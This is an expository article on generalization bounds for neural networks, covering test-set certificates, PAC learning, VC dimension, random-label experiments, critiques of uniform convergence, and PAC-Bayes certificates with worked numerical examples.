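# What PAC, VC and PAC-Bayes generalization bounds certify about neural networks

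## What a generalization bound promises

A generalization bound is a theorem that gives an upper limit on a model's average error on new data, based on its performance on a sample from the same source. Such a limit is useful because people train models to use them on new inputs, and nobody can check all of those inputs beforehand. Statisticians and computer scientists have been proving these theorems since the 1960s, in a field called statistical learning theory.

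A large neural network can fit almost any labels on its training data, even random ones, so a good score on that data is weak evidence by itself that the network will do well on new data. Some bounds instead use examples kept out of training. Others start from the score on the training data and add a penalty for how much freedom training had in choosing the model. Most of the theory concerns the size of that penalty.

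For example, a network might label photographs uploaded to a pet-adoption website "cat" or "dog". The distribution gives the probability that each possible photograph, with its correct label, turns up among the uploads. The loss measures how bad the network's output is on one example, here 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The network's risk is its average loss over the distribution, which here is the chance that it mislabels the next upload. Its empirical risk is its average loss on the photographs we have, so 300 mistakes in 10,000 photographs give an empirical risk of 3%. We can compute the empirical risk but not the risk, because we have only samples from the distribution. The generalization gap is the risk minus the empirical risk on the training data.

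The standard theorems also assume that the examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each photograph comes from the same distribution and none influences which others turn up. Ten photographs of one dog from one owner would violate this assumption. In *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, Langford (2005) calls independent sampling the "only unverifiable assumption" behind the tutorial's bounds, and adds that anyone who applies them must judge case by case whether it holds.

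### A certificate from fresh photographs

Suppose the engineers finish training, freeze the network, and only then collect 10,000 new uploads as a test set. Since the network no longer changes, each new photograph behaves like one flip of a biased coin that lands on "error" with a probability equal to the risk. Measuring the risk then means estimating the coin's bias from 10,000 flips. An unlucky draw can make the measured error too low, because the test set may contain more than its share of easy photographs.

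Wassily Hoeffding put a limit on that kind of bad luck in *Probability Inequalities for Sums of Bounded Random Variables*, a paper of 1963. For n independent examples with losses between 0 and 1, the probability that the risk exceeds the empirical risk by ε or more is at most e^(−2nε²). To get a usable number out of this, the engineers pick the probability of failure that they will tolerate, which is the confidence parameter δ (delta). They set e^(−2nε²) equal to δ and solve for ε. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the test set,

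risk ≤ empirical risk + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

For δ = 0.05, ln(1/δ) is about 3.0. Dividing by 20,000 gives 0.00015, and the square root of that is 0.0122. So, with 95% confidence, the true error exceeds the measured error by at most about 1.2 percentage points. A certificate is a numerical upper limit on risk that comes from data and holds with a stated confidence. A network with a measured error of 3% gets a certificate of 4.2% at 95% confidence.

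The formula includes nothing about the network, such as its architecture, its number of parameters or how it was trained. It doesn't include the data distribution either, because Hoeffding's bound requires only that each loss lie within a known range, so the same 1.2 points apply to photographs of pets and to X-rays.

Because of the square root, halving the margin takes four times as many examples. The online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, in *Generalization in Classification*, calculates that a margin of one percentage point at 95% confidence needs roughly 15,000 examples. Many popular benchmarks have about 10,000, and the textbook remarks that thousands of papers a year nonetheless present improvements of a point or less as important.

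Hoeffding's formula is also somewhat loose when errors are rare. Langford recommends computing the binomial distribution exactly, which for 300 errors in 10,000 lowers the certified limit from 4.2% to about 3.3%. If the network makes no errors, the limit is at most ln(1/δ)/n, here 0.03%, but never zero. Langford objects to the common practice of reporting the average plus or minus two standard deviations because, when there are no errors, it gives an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies that the true error rate must be zero.

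### Why the training error does not qualify

The same formula does not give a valid bound when the engineers use the error on their training photographs. Dive into Deep Learning gives the counterexample of a program that stores every training photograph with its label, looks up the label when given one of those photographs, and guesses otherwise. Its training error is zero, so with 10,000 training photographs the formula would put its risk at no more than 1.2%. If there are two equally common labels, its true risk is 50%.

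The derivation fails for training photographs. It treats each photograph as a coin flip with a fixed bias, which requires the network to be chosen before the photograph is drawn, but training photographs help determine which network is chosen. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (Seldin, 2025) describes a way to tell the two situations apart. Exchanging one test photograph for another from the same source leaves the network unchanged, whereas exchanging a training photograph may well produce a different network. The trained network therefore suits the training photographs better than it suits typical uploads.

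Selection alone can cause this problem, even without memorizing. Seldin compares it to a coach who asks a line of archers for one trial shot each and sends the one who shoots best to the competition. With enough poor archers, one of them will probably hit the bull's-eye by accident. Similarly, if 1,000 worthless networks each guess at random on ten photographs, there is about a 62% chance that at least one gets all ten right. If we then select that network and report its score, the score is due only to luck.

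If the engineers try a second network because the first did badly on the test photographs, and keep whichever scored better, they have used the test set for selection, even if they still call it a test set. Its error estimate then tends to be too low. Dive into Deep Learning gives an example with 20 classifiers, each with a 5% chance of a misleading score. Those chances add up to 100%, so the engineers can no longer rule out that at least one of the 20 scores is misleading.

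### Paying for the search

That multiplication also shows how to fix the problem. By the union bound, the chance that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their separate chances, whether or not the events are independent.

Call the set of models from which training may choose the hypothesis class, and suppose that it is finite and that the engineers fixed it before seeing any data. For each single model in the class, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a misleadingly good score to e^(−2nε²). The chance that any model in the class gets one is then at most the size of the class times e^(−2nε²). Setting this product equal to δ and solving as before gives a limit that holds, with probability at least 1 − δ, for every model in the class at once:

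risk ≤ empirical risk + √( ( ln(size of class) + ln(1/δ) ) / (2n) ).

The limit holds for all the models at once, so it holds for the one that training selects, whatever the training method. Here n can be the number of training examples and the empirical risk can be the training error.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, points out that the margin depends on the logarithm of the number of candidate models, which grows slowly. With 10,000 training photographs and δ = 0.05, the margin is 1.2 points for a single model, 2.2 for a choice among 1,000 models, and 2.9 for a choice among a million.

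The tolerated failure probability need not be divided equally among the candidates. The engineers may assign more of it to models they expect to do well, provided they set the shares before looking at the data. Langford gives the example of a weather rule that always predicts "no rain" and is wrong on 38 days out of 100. If those are fresh test days, Hoeffding's inequality places the true error between 26% and 50%, at 90% confidence. If they are training days, and the forecaster had assigned a tenth of the failure probability to this rule, the interval widens to between 22% and 54%.

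One million parameters of 32 bits each allow 2^32,000,000 different neural networks, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 22 million. With 10,000 training photographs, the penalty is about 33, or 3,300 percentage points. The theorem still holds, but its limit is uninformative because an error rate can never exceed 100%. Learning theorists call a bound vacuous when it is no better than what random guessing already guarantees, so with two equally common labels, any limit of 50% or more is vacuous. Reducing the penalty to one percentage point would take about 110 billion training photographs.

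Much of this penalty is unnecessary. Two networks that differ only in the last digit of one parameter make nearly the same mistakes on the same photographs, yet the union bound counts them as two separate chances of a lucky result. Langford considers the extreme case of a class whose classifiers are all identical, where the right limit is the plain test-set bound with no penalty. The number of models is therefore the wrong measure of how much freedom training had. If the parameters can be arbitrary real numbers, the class is infinite and the formula gives no useful limit. The oldest replacement for the count is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that a class can label in every possible way.

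Testing a network on 10,000 fresh photographs measures its error to within 1.2 percentage points. Langford's reason for wanting a bound that uses only the training data is that holding out test examples leaves fewer for training, which can do serious harm when data are scarce. Such bounds can also guide the design of learning algorithms. They appeal to theorists because a test set can show that a network generalizes but not why anyone should have expected it to. Still, Langford judged in 2005 that only a small fraction of the work on training-set bounds had proved useful on real problems.

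### Probably, approximately correct

The best-known vocabulary for these guarantees comes from computer science. Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, asked which kinds of rule a machine could provably learn from examples in a feasible amount of time. Valiant counts a class of rules as learnable if one algorithm works for every rule in the class and every distribution of examples. Its running time must grow only polynomially with the size of the rule, the number of variables and the accuracy demanded, and with high probability it must output a rule that errs on only a small part of the distribution. (Valiant's own version was stricter about one kind of error, since the learned rule could miss a few positive cases but could never wrongly answer yes.) This framework became known as PAC learning, for "probably approximately correct".

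"Probably" and "approximately" refer to two different probabilities, and people who quote certificates often confuse them. Valiant's paper uses a single adjustable number to control both, which makes them easy to confuse, though he notes that two separate numbers would be more precise.

Valiant's urn example shows the difference between the two probabilities. The urn holds a very large number of marbles of ten types, in unknown proportions, and someone draws a sample to learn which types there are. By Valiant's formula, about 2,900 draws are enough to be more than 99% sure that the types missing from the sample make up less than 1% of the urn. Being 99% sure means that fewer than one in a hundred such samples would miss types that make up 1% or more of the urn. Even after a good sample, the next marble drawn can still be of a missing type, with a probability of less than 1%.

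The pet classifier's certificate has the same two parts. If a hundred teams each drew their own 10,000 test photographs and computed a limit at δ = 0.05, we would expect at most about five of the limits to be false. No team could tell from its own data whether its limit was false. The 4.2% is a rate of mistakes on new uploads, and users of the website would encounter those mistakes even if the certificate were correct.

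Confidence is also much easier to raise than accuracy. Cutting δ from one in twenty to one in a million only widens the margin from 1.2 to 2.6 points, because δ enters the bound through a logarithm. But higher confidence in the certificate does not lower the network's error rate, so a certificate with "99.9999% confidence" may still permit the network to be wrong on one photograph in twenty.

PAC learnability is a guarantee about an algorithm and a class of rules, made before any data are collected, whereas a certificate applies to one trained model and one sample. A model can have a certificate without a guarantee of PAC learnability. For example, a test set can be used to certify a network even if nobody has a theory of why its training worked.

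### What to ask of a certificate

Anyone relying on a certificate needs to know which model it covers. The test-set bound covers only the frozen network, so it no longer applies after further training. Some training-set bounds cover a classifier that nobody deploys. The PAC-Bayes bound, for example, can give useful numbers for neural networks, but Langford notes that it applies to a randomized classifier that picks new parameters for every prediction.

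The confidence matters too, along with the number of models or certificates that share it, for the reason that the 20 classifiers made plain.

The meaning of a bound also depends on the loss. Counting each mistake as 1 is harmless when classifying cats and dogs, but in other tasks some mistakes are much worse than others. Seldin gives the example of a fire alarm in a house worth 3,000,000 Danish kroner, where a false alarm costs 2,000 kroner. A missed fire costs 1,500 times as much as a false alarm, but a bound on the plain error rate doesn't show which of the two mistakes the alarm tends to make.

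Finally, the 4.2% refers to the distribution of uploads to one website while the engineers were collecting the test set. If the site starts to accept photographs from night cameras, the certificate still holds for the old uploads, but the formula gives no limit on the error for the new ones.

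## VC dimension and why it says little about large networks

The finite-class formula counts every network separately, even when two networks label all the training photographs alike. In a 1971 paper, the mathematicians Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis instead counted how many different labelings a class can produce on a finite set of inputs. Even an infinite class produces only finitely many labelings of 10,000 photographs, so their count can give a bound where the finite-class formula gives none.

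### Shattering

Suppose the inputs are points on a line and each rule in the class answers "yes" inside some interval and "no" outside it. Given two points, an interval can contain both, only the left one, only the right one, or neither. A class shatters a set of inputs if it can label them in every possible way, so intervals shatter two points. They cannot shatter three, because an interval that contains the outer two also contains the middle one. The VC dimension of a class is the size of the largest set it can shatter, which is 2 for intervals.

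Classifiers that label points in the plane "yes" on one side of a straight line and "no" on the other have VC dimension 3. They can shatter the three corners of a triangle, but no set of four points. If one of the four lies inside the triangle formed by the others, no line separates it from them. If the four are the corners of a convex quadrilateral, no line separates one diagonal pair from the other. Three points in a row can't be shattered either, but the definition requires only that some set of three can be.

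In these examples the VC dimension is close to the number of adjustable parameters, but this is not always true. *From Approximation to Emergence* gives the example of a classifier that answers "yes" wherever a sine wave is positive. Its only parameter is the wave's frequency, yet its VC dimension is infinite, because a fast enough wave can match any pattern of labels on any number of suitably placed points.

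### The VC bound

There are 2^n ways to put two labels on n inputs. The Sauer–Shelah lemma limits how many of them a class of VC dimension d can produce. The limit is the number of ways to choose at most d of the n inputs,

C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,d),

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k inputs from n. When n is at least d, this sum is no larger than (en/d)^d. Up to d inputs, the number of labelings can double with each added input. Beyond d it grows only like a power of n. On 100 points, intervals produce 1 + 100 + 4,950 = 5,051 labelings, out of about 10^30.

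The proof of the VC bound compares the training sample with an imagined second sample of the same size, so it has to count labelings on only 2n inputs. The logarithm of that count takes the place of the logarithm of the number of models. In the textbook form that *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025) restates, with probability at least 1 − δ, every model in the class satisfies

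|risk − empirical risk| ≤ C √( ( d ln(n/d) + ln(1/δ) ) / n ),

where C is a constant that does not depend on the class or the distribution. For lines in the plane and 10,000 training points, the lemma allows about 1.3 trillion labelings of 20,000 points. Apart from the constant, the infinite class of lines therefore costs about as much as a finite class of 1.3 trillion models.

Like the finite-class formula, this limit holds for all the models in the class at once, a guarantee called uniform convergence. A class has the uniform convergence property if, for any margin and any δ, some sample size is large enough for the guarantee to hold whatever the distribution. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains the central theorem of the field, which is that a class has this property exactly when its capacity is finite, where capacity means VC dimension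 if there are two labels.

### A million weights and 60,000 images

Many neural networks use the ReLU, an operation between layers that replaces negative numbers with zero. In *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017) proved that the maximum VC dimension of such a network with W weights and L layers lies between c·W·L·log(W/L) and C·W·L·log W, for some constants c and C. For realistic networks, the maximum is therefore on the order of W·L·log W.

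The proof of the lower bound uses a network that stores a table of labels in the binary digits of its weights. An early layer selects the weight that holds the relevant part of the table, and later layers extract that weight's digits a block at a time. More layers can extract more digits, so a deep network can have a larger VC dimension than a shallow one with the same number of weights.

For a network with a million weights in ten layers, W·L·ln W is about 138 million. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images. Even without knowing the constants, we can see that the VC bound is too loose to be useful here.

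The finite-class formula does no better. For a million weights of 32 bits each, its penalty is about 33 with 10,000 photographs and 13.6 with 60,000 images. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so both penalties are too large to be informative. The penalty falls below 1 only if the class has fewer than about 2^173,000 members, which is equivalent to about a sixth of a bit per weight.

A limit of 13.6 allows every error rate from 0 to 100%, so it is no evidence that the network generalizes badly or well. The same network might misclassify 3% of fresh images, and a test set could certify that. Sterkenburg and colleagues make the general point that a guarantee for every possible distribution requires a class of finite capacity. A network from a much richer class can still do well on a particular distribution.

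### Networks that fit random labels

An experiment in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) gave strong evidence that a sharper analysis of the same classes would not give useful limits either. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained standard image classifiers twice, once on the true labels and once after replacing every label with a random one. Random labels bear no relation to the images, so nothing learned from them could help with new images.

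The network trained on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten categories, had about 1.6 million parameters. The results below are from runs without extra measures against overfitting, and include those of a larger network on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 categories.

| Data and labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, true | 100% | 85.75% |
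| CIFAR-10, random | 100% | 9.78% |
| ImageNet, true | 99.53% | 59.80% |
| ImageNet, random | 95.20% | 0.11% |

The researchers did not adjust the training settings for the random labels, and training took longer only by a small constant factor. Common measures against overfitting did not reliably prevent memorization. With two of them in use, the ImageNet network still fitted 91% of the random labels. On CIFAR-10, however, an older design, AlexNet, failed to fit the random labels once the researchers penalized large weights.

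A bound that depends only on the hypothesis class, the number of examples and δ must hold for every distribution, including one in which labels are assigned at random. On CIFAR-10 with random labels, the gap between training error and test error was about 90 percentage points, so a valid bound must allow a gap that large, unless the draw was very unlucky. The bound does not depend on the labels, so it gives the same figure for the correctly labeled photographs, where the gap was only 14 points. Random guessing among ten equally common categories already gives 90% error, so the bound is vacuous. A better proof cannot change this unless the bound also uses other information.

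Fitting one random labeling does not prove that a network can fit all of them. Zhang and colleagues therefore also proved that, for any n distinct inputs of k numbers each, some two-layer ReLU network with 2n + k weights can produce any labels. For the 60,000 MNIST images of 784 pixels each, 120,784 weights are enough.

The same objection applies to Rademacher complexity, a later alternative to the VC dimension. It measures how well the models in a class can match random labels on the actual training inputs. If the models can match random labels almost perfectly, the complexity is close to its maximum and the resulting bound is trivial.

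### Counting only the networks that training finds

Training on real photographs may reach only a small part of the class, and the experiment does not rule out a bound that covers just that part. After 2016, many researchers tried to describe that part by the size of the weights or by how far the weights move from their starting values.

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, began by testing bounds of this kind on five-layer networks trained on MNIST. Their measurements imply that ten times as much training data cut the test error by a factor of about 2.7, while the bounds grew by a factor of nearly 5. With more examples to fit, the weights moved further from their starting values, and this outweighed the benefit of the larger sample. The effect was strong when the networks were trained on one example at a time and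 weaker with larger batches.

They then asked whether a better description of the reachable models could solve the problem. They considered the smallest class that could work, which contains only the models that training produces on samples from the true distribution. They also let the bound ignore a fraction δ of the possible samples.

Their main example is a linear classifier whose input has two kinds of coordinates. A few carry a clean signal about the label, and a very large number carry only random noise. The classifier multiplies each coordinate by a weight, adds the results, and predicts the label from the sign of the total. One step of training gives the signal coordinates the right weights, but it also adds each training example's noise to the other weights.

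We count points towards the correct label as positive. The signal contributes 4 points on any input. On a training example, the noise adds about 32 more, because the weights contain a copy of that noise. On a fresh input, the noise is unrelated to the stored copies and adds almost nothing, so the total stays near 4 and the classifier is nearly always right. If we reverse the sign of the noise in every training example, each one scores about 4 − 32 = −28, and the classifier gets them all wrong.

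The reversed training set is as probable as the original because the noise is symmetric around zero. A uniform convergence bound may fail on some training sets, but they must be the same ones for every model. If it fails on at most a quarter of them, then at least half the time it holds on both the original and the reversed set. It must then cover the classifier trained on the original and tested on the reversed set. This classifier's risk is at most a small ε, but its error on the reversed set is 100%. The bound must therefore be at least 1 − ε, even though the true generalization gap is at most ε.

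The bound fails because it has to cover combinations of model and sample that training never produces, such as a model trained on one set with its training error computed on the reversed version of that set.

For a neural network, Nagarajan and Kolter gave experimental evidence, not a full proof. They trained a wide two-layer ReLU network to tell apart points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1. Its test error fell steadily with more training data. Yet when they moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label, the network misclassified all the moved points. They conjecture that large networks in general learn a boundary that is simple overall but has tiny distortions around the training points.

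Nagarajan and Kolter's examples are constructed, and their argument covers only two-sided bounds, which also limit how far the empirical risk can lie above the risk. Nearly all existing techniques are two-sided, and they show that PAC-Bayes bounds also become nearly vacuous in these examples. They do not rule out that uniform convergence works for networks trained with an explicit penalty on the weights.

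### Why no bound can be tight everywhere

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) evaluated more than 40 proposed measures of generalization on over 10,000 image networks and found some promising ones and some surprising failures. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) responded with a mathematical reason for such failures. They call a bound uniformly tight if it stays close to the true risk for every training algorithm and every distribution.

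Suppose a class shatters d equally likely inputs, the training set contains at most half of them, and an algorithm returns a model that fits the training set perfectly. If the algorithm has a built-in preference for this model and the model is the true rule, its risk is zero. If the algorithm instead picked it arbitrarily from all the models that fit, the model will be wrong on about half of the unseen inputs, so its risk is about one quarter or more. The training set and the model can be the same in both cases, so any risk estimate based only on them must be off by at least about one eighth in one case. Gastpar and colleagues prove that this happens for a large share of the combinations of algorithm and distribution.

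Even when a bound takes the algorithm into account, it cannot be tight for all distributions if the class is rich enough and the algorithm learns some of its rules well. In one example with 11 possible labels, any estimate of the risk is off by about 0.45 or more at least 40% of the time, and guessing by coin flip would do about as well.

A test set avoids the problem because it supplies new data. Gastpar and colleagues acknowledge that people disagree about how many published bounds their theorems cover, and that the theorems do not show any particular bound to be loose for any particular network. One can also reply that a certificate only has to be small for the network in question, not tight everywhere. The theorems matter more to those who want a formula that explains why networks generalize, but such formulas have other problems too. *Position* (Zhang and Louis, 2025) reports that a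 slight change in the learning rate, which hardly affects a network's performance, can make a widely used measure rise with more data instead of falling.

### Replies and recent assessments

Several defenders of uniform convergence accept that it fails for the trained model and apply it to something closely related instead. *In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy, 2019) compares the trained model with a surrogate, such as the model the same training would have produced from noiseless labels. Uniform convergence can hold for the surrogates, and the rest of the proof bounds how much the two models differ. This helps explain good performance, but someone with only noisy labels cannot compute that surrogate, so the proof does not directly provide a certificate.

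Another reply to Nagarajan and Kolter's argument is to require the bound to be accurate only for models with zero training error. This excludes the pairs used in their argument, since a model that gets the whole reversed set wrong does not have zero error on it. *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* (2020) showed that, for one linear regression problem, this restricted form of uniform convergence succeeds where the ordinary form fails. *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (Koehler, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) extended this to a broad family of linear regression problems, but its proof requires Gaussian inputs. Neither result covers deep networks trained on photographs.

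Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, agrees that VC dimension and Rademacher complexity do not explain why large networks generalize, but argues that this doesn't call for a new theory. Some older bounds, including PAC-Bayes, let the theorist give some models more weight before seeing the data. The size of the class then doesn't loosen the bound, provided training selects a model that was given a large share of the weight. Wilson gives the example of a degree-150 polynomial with a penalty that is larger for higher-power terms. This polynomial can fit pure noise, but when the data are simple, training produces a simple curve.

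Sterkenburg and colleagues, however, writing in August 2026, find that the classical theorems, though still true, have little to offer when a model from a very rich class fits its training data perfectly and still does well on new data. They also doubt explanations based on how simple the individual model is, because a model with a short description in one encoding may have a long one in another. Wilson's bound is valid for any encoding or weighting fixed before the data arrive, but an unsuitable choice makes it loose. A useful bound requires a weighting that favors the kind of network that training will later find.

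## PAC-Bayes bounds and the first useful numbers

PAC-Bayes bounds, which David McAllester introduced in the late 1990s, do not require counting the models in the class. Before seeing any data, engineers choose a probability distribution, called the prior, over all possible settings of the network's weights. After training, they choose another distribution, the posterior, which favors settings that do well on the training data. The penalty in the bound depends on how far the posterior is from the prior.

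KL divergence measures how far the posterior Q has moved from the prior P. If P and Q have densities p and q, then KL(Q‖P) is the average of ln(q(w)/p(w)) over weight settings w drawn from Q, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Suppose Q is the prior restricted to a region that held a thousandth of the prior's probability. Inside that region q is 1,000 times p, so the divergence is ln(1,000), or 6.9 nats. The union bound with unequal shares gives the same penalty to a single model that received a thousandth of the failure probability, and PAC-Bayes extends this penalty from single models to whole regions.

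The extension is necessary because weights are real-valued. A Gaussian (bell-shaped) prior gives probability zero to any exact setting of the weights, so a posterior consisting of one network would have an infinite divergence from it. A region has positive probability, so a posterior spread over a region can have a finite divergence, which is smaller for a wide region than for a narrow one. If the prior and the posterior are Gaussians with the same spread, moving the mean of one weight by s standard deviations adds s²/2 nats to the divergence, and the contributions of independent weights add up. If a million weights each move by a tenth of a standard deviation, the divergence is 5,000 nats. The corresponding term in the finite-class formula is about 22 million nats for a million 32-bit weights, however little training changes them.

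### The bound and a worked example

Let L(Q) be the average risk of the networks drawn from Q, and L̂(Q) their average empirical risk on n training examples. Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2020), in *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks*, give McAllester's bound in a modern form. With probability at least 1 − δ, every posterior Q satisfies

L(Q) ≤ L̂(Q) + √( ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ) ) / (2n) ).

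This resembles the finite-class formula, with the divergence in place of the logarithm of the class size. John Langford and Matthias Seeger derived a tighter version in 2001, and Andreas Maurer sharpened it in 2004:

kl( L̂(Q) ‖ L(Q) ) ≤ ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ) ) / n.

Here kl(a‖b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)) is the KL divergence between two Bernoulli distributions with error probabilities a and b. The inequality has no closed-form solution for L(Q), so the largest risk that satisfies it is found numerically.

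With 60,000 training examples, a divergence of 5,000 nats, an average training error of 2% and δ = 0.05, the term ln(2√n/δ) is 9.2, so the right-hand side is 5,009.2/60,000, or 0.0835. McAllester's version adds the square root of half of that, 20.4 percentage points, to the training error, giving a certificate of 22.4%. The tighter version gives a certificate of 13.4%, because kl(0.02‖0.134) is about 0.0835.

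The versions differ this much because an error rate near zero varies less from sample to sample than one near 50%, and McAllester's version doesn't take this into account. With no training errors, McAllester's version would give a limit of 20.4% and the tighter version 8.0%. Almost all of the penalty comes from the divergence. If the posterior had equaled the prior and the training error had still been 2%, the tighter version would give 2.3%.

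### Why the bound holds

The proof starts with a change of measure, an inequality that turns a fact about the prior into a fact about any posterior. For any function f of the weights,

average of f under Q ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln( average of e^f under P ).

To see why, we can subtract the divergence from the left-hand side, which leaves the average under Q of ln(e^f · p/q). An average of logarithms is never larger than the logarithm of the average, so this is at most the logarithm of the average of e^f · p/q under Q. The average inside this logarithm is at most the average of e^f under P.

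Let f(w) be n·kl(L̂(w)‖L(w)), which is large when the training error of network w is far from its true error. The remaining step, called concentration, is to prove that e^f is rarely large under the prior. For one network fixed in advance, mistakes on the training examples behave like flips of a biased coin, and Maurer showed that the average of e^f over all possible training sets is then at most 2√n. The same bound holds if we also average over networks drawn from the prior.

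By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative quantity exceeds 1/δ times its average with probability at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ over the training set, the average of e^f under P is at most 2√n/δ. Substituting this into the change of measure inequality bounds n times the average of kl(L̂(w)‖L(w)) under Q. Because kl is convex, kl(L̂(Q)‖L(Q)) is at most that average, and dividing by n gives the theorem.

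An unlucky training set can make the bound fail only in the step that averages over the prior. The change of measure that follows holds for every posterior Q at once, with no further risk of failure, so the engineers can compare as many posteriors as they like and even train the posterior to make the bound small.

### What the prior may depend on

The prior must not depend on the data used to compute the bound, because the concentration step averages over training sets while holding the prior fixed. Otherwise, someone could train the network and then use the posterior as the prior. The divergence between them would be zero, and a network that had merely memorized its training set would get an error bound close to 0%.

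The prior may depend on anything else, such as the network's architecture, its random initial weights or a separate dataset. It also doesn't have to represent anyone's beliefs. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues stress that it is only a reference distribution, and that the posterior need not be derived from it by Bayes' rule.

### The first nonvacuous bounds for deep networks

In 2001 Langford and Rich Caruana computed PAC-Bayes bounds for networks with two hidden units. Their method estimated how far each weight could move without raising the training error. It does not scale, because hardly any single weight matters by itself in a very large network.

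Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, instead trained the posterior to minimize the bound. They split the MNIST digits into two groups, 0 to 4 and 5 to 9, and trained six networks on 55,000 images. The networks had between 0.3 million and 2.4 million weights, and ordinary training brought their training error almost to zero. Dziugaite and Roy then started from the trained weights and adjusted a Gaussian posterior with a separate mean and spread for each weight. They centered the prior on the random initial weights and could choose its width after training, because they had listed the permitted widths beforehand and divided the failure probability among them.

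The bounds on error ranged from 16.1% to 22.3%, at 96.5% confidence. The networks drawn from the posteriors had test errors of 3.2% to 3.5%. The network with the tightest bound had a divergence of 5,144 nats, close to the 5,000 in the worked example. The largest network had five times as many weights, but its bound was only about six percentage points higher. Training on random labels raised the divergence to about 201,000 nats and made the bound vacuous.

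Dziugaite and Roy hypothesized that ordinary training works when it ends in a flat minimum, a large region of weight settings that perform almost equally well. The posterior can stay wide in such a region, which keeps the divergence low. Their measurements fit this hypothesis, since with true labels the originally trained weights lay well inside the region covered by the final posterior.

### The certificate covers a randomized network

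L(Q) is an average over networks, so the certificate covers a classifier that draws new weights from Q for every prediction. People normally deploy a network with one fixed set of weights, such as the center of the posterior, and the theorem doesn't bound that network's error. With a certificate of 13.4%, up to 27% of the networks drawn from Q could be wrong more than half the time, and the center could be as bad as any of them.

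In practice the center usually does better than the randomized network. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues measured both on all ten MNIST digits and all ten CIFAR-10 categories. The table shows their best certificate for each setup. A random prior is centered on random initial weights.

| Network and prior | Certificate | Test error, randomized | Test error, center |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected, random prior | 31.55% | 9.21% | 5.58% |
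| MNIST, convolutional, random prior | 21.65% | 5.13% | 2.57% |
| MNIST, convolutional, prior trained on 50% of the data | 1.55% | 1.04% | 1.05% |
| CIFAR-10, 15 layers, prior trained on 70% of the data | 16.67% | 14.75% | 14.80% |

One way to remove the randomness is to take a majority vote of the networks in Q. The vote can be wrong only on inputs where at least half of Q is wrong, so its risk is at most twice L(Q). In the worked example, this gives a bound of 26.8%. Biggs and Guedj, in *Non-Vacuous Generalisation Bounds for Shallow Neural Networks*, avoid randomized predictions by rewriting an ordinary network as such a vote. They call this a partial solution, since it works only for networks with a single hidden layer and certain activation functions.

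Another way uses margins. *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (Yi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) restates a theorem about a fixed network whose outputs barely change when random noise is added to its weights. The theorem requires that, with probability at least one half, the noise moves every output by less than γ/4 on every possible input. It then bounds the fixed network's risk, but it counts a training example as correct only if the right label's score beats all others by more than γ. The penalty is also larger, at 4√( (KL + ln(6n/δ)) / (n − 1) ). With the worked example's numbers, this penalty is about 116 percentage points, so the bound would be vacuous.

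### Training the prior on part of the data

The low certificates in the table come from trained priors. For MNIST, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues trained an ordinary network on half of the 60,000 images and centered the prior on its weights. They trained the posterior on all the images, but computed the certificate only from the half not used to train the prior. The theorem's condition holds because the prior does not depend on the data used to compute the bound.

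The posterior then hardly moves from the prior. For the convolutional network on MNIST, the divergence was about 0.0001 nats per example, and the test error was 1.04% for both the center of the prior and the randomized posterior. Nearly all the learning had taken place in the prior, and the other 30,000 images served mainly to check the result, so they could have been used as an ordinary test set. If the prior's center had also misclassified 1.04% of them, a test-set bound would have certified its error at no more than 1.2%, and would have applied to one fixed network rather than a randomized one.

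On CIFAR-10 the posterior sometimes did learn from the reserved images, but this made the certificate worse. For a nine-layer network with a prior trained on half the data, the center of the prior had a test error of 25.2%. One training objective produced a randomized network with a test error of 23.1% and a certificate of 37.3%. Another produced one with a test error of 25.4%, no better than the prior's, but a tighter certificate of 29.0%.

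García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025), in *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates for neural networks*, conclude that on tasks like CIFAR-10, using a trained prior amounts to a train-test split with the added complexity of PAC-Bayes. They therefore leave trained priors out of their work.

### How far random priors get

García-Pérez and colleagues derived tighter approximations to the Seeger-Maurer bound and a way to train directly for a low bound on the error rate. Earlier methods trained on a smooth substitute for the error rate, because the error rate itself has no useful gradient.

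For a fully connected network on MNIST, their new methods gave a best certificate of 31.5%, a large improvement on the 42.5% that an older training objective gave in their own runs. But Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues had already reported 31.55% for a network of the same design, so the best published figure hardly changed in five years.

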